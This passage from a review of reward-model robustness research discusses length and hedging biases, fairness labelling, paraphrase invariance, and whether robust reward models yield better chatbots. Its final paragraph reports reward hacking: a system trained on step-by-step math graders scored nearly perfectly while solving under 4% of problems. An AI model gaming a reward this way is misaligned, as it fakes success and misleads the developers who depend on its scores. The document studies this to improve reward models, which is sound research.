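*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test that is harder to interpret. It measures how far ten changes lower the Bradley–Terry probability of the better response, even if the ranking stays the same. In its table for chat prompts, 22 of 26 reward models had a statistically significant fall for at least one change to the responses (the accompanying text gives 21), and 15 also had one for a change to the prompt. Replacing words with synonyms and translating the responses did the most damage. But part of the fall after translation could be correct, because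 somebody who asks a question in English and gets two answers in another language may reasonably care less about which is better.

Trying to remove one preference can also create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models school maths problems with a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180 and a padded correct one of about 480. An older model favoured the padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised it and sometimes scored the incorrect answer above the padded correct one. The paper's standard is only that length alone shouldn't make a wrong answer beat a right one.

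For expressions of doubt, they specify that a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hesitant correct one, followed by a hesitant incorrect answer and then a direct incorrect one. The words "I'm not entirely sure" may therefore lower the score of a correct answer but should not lower that of an incorrect one. A list of neutral phrases can't express this rule, because the phrase's effect on the score should depend on whether the answer that follows is correct. Adding doubt to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced this bias and the length bias by finding the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to each feature and removing it. The technique didn't work well for flattery.

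Demir and colleagues make the decision separately for each pair of prompts. A language model applied a labelling policy that they had developed with experts:

| Label | Pairs | What the chatbot should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions for a black or a white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the information | Notable female or male filmmakers |
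| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

They call these labels contestable, and plan to release the pairs but not the scoring rubrics. The labels at least let others dispute the decision. Crome leaves much of the same decision to the language model that lists the attributes, and a developer who never reads the list won't know whether it includes kindness.

Preferences also vary from person to person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) judges responses by whether they meet a particular user's requirements, and reports that reward models' preferences are robust to paraphrasing. These requirements concern content. If a user had asked for a formal tone, a paraphrase that lost the tone would change how well the response met the request.

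### Does a robust reward train a better chatbot?

Wu and colleagues had a chatbot write 64 responses to each prompt and let a reward model choose the best. A language model acting as judge preferred the choices of a reward model trained to score paraphrases equally over those of a standard one in up to 59% of cases. The judge had also written the training paraphrases, and no people took part. To rule out a preference for longer answers, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 to 250 pairs of nearly equal length. The figures were then 58% and 57% for choosing among responses, and 52% for a chatbot fine-tuned on the chosen responses. Only the 52% result involves training a policy, and with so few pairs it could easily be due to chance.

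Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4 as the judge. When the reward models chose from four responses, Crome's choice won 28% of comparisons and a standard reward model's won 14%. With 32 responses, the figures were 45% and 22%. The rest were ties. Excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of the time in both cases. Crome is also more accurate on ordinary inputs, so its advantage can't be attributed to robustness alone.

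Zang and colleagues trained chatbots with ten reward models, five that had done well in their audit and five that had done badly. They used each reward model to train one chatbot on clean data and another on data with typing errors, odd formatting and similar changes. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the worse its second chatbot did against its first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Messy training data therefore do more harm when the reward model is fragile. But the researchers compared each chatbot only with the other one trained using the same reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robust reward models produced better chatbots overall. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) directly compares chatbots trained with different reward models. A language-model judge preferred those whose reward models had been trained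 on inputs designed to fool them.

Demir and colleagues studied how training affects invariance. Ordinary training with GRPO made a chatbot more helpful, but also made its answers differ more by race and gender. Their best fix took responses written for a woman and for a man, swapped the gendered words in one set, and scored both sets under the same prompt, so that any constant shift cancelled. Training then penalised the difference between the two average scores. The resulting chatbot earned about as much reward on other prompts as the ordinarily trained one and treated the groups more alike, though not as evenly as before training.

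A reward model can be stable under rewording and still be unfit for training. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. It finds that leading graders barely change their scores when a solution is reworded, as they should, but often fail to lower them sharply when its logic is broken. A system trained on their grades earned nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the problems right.
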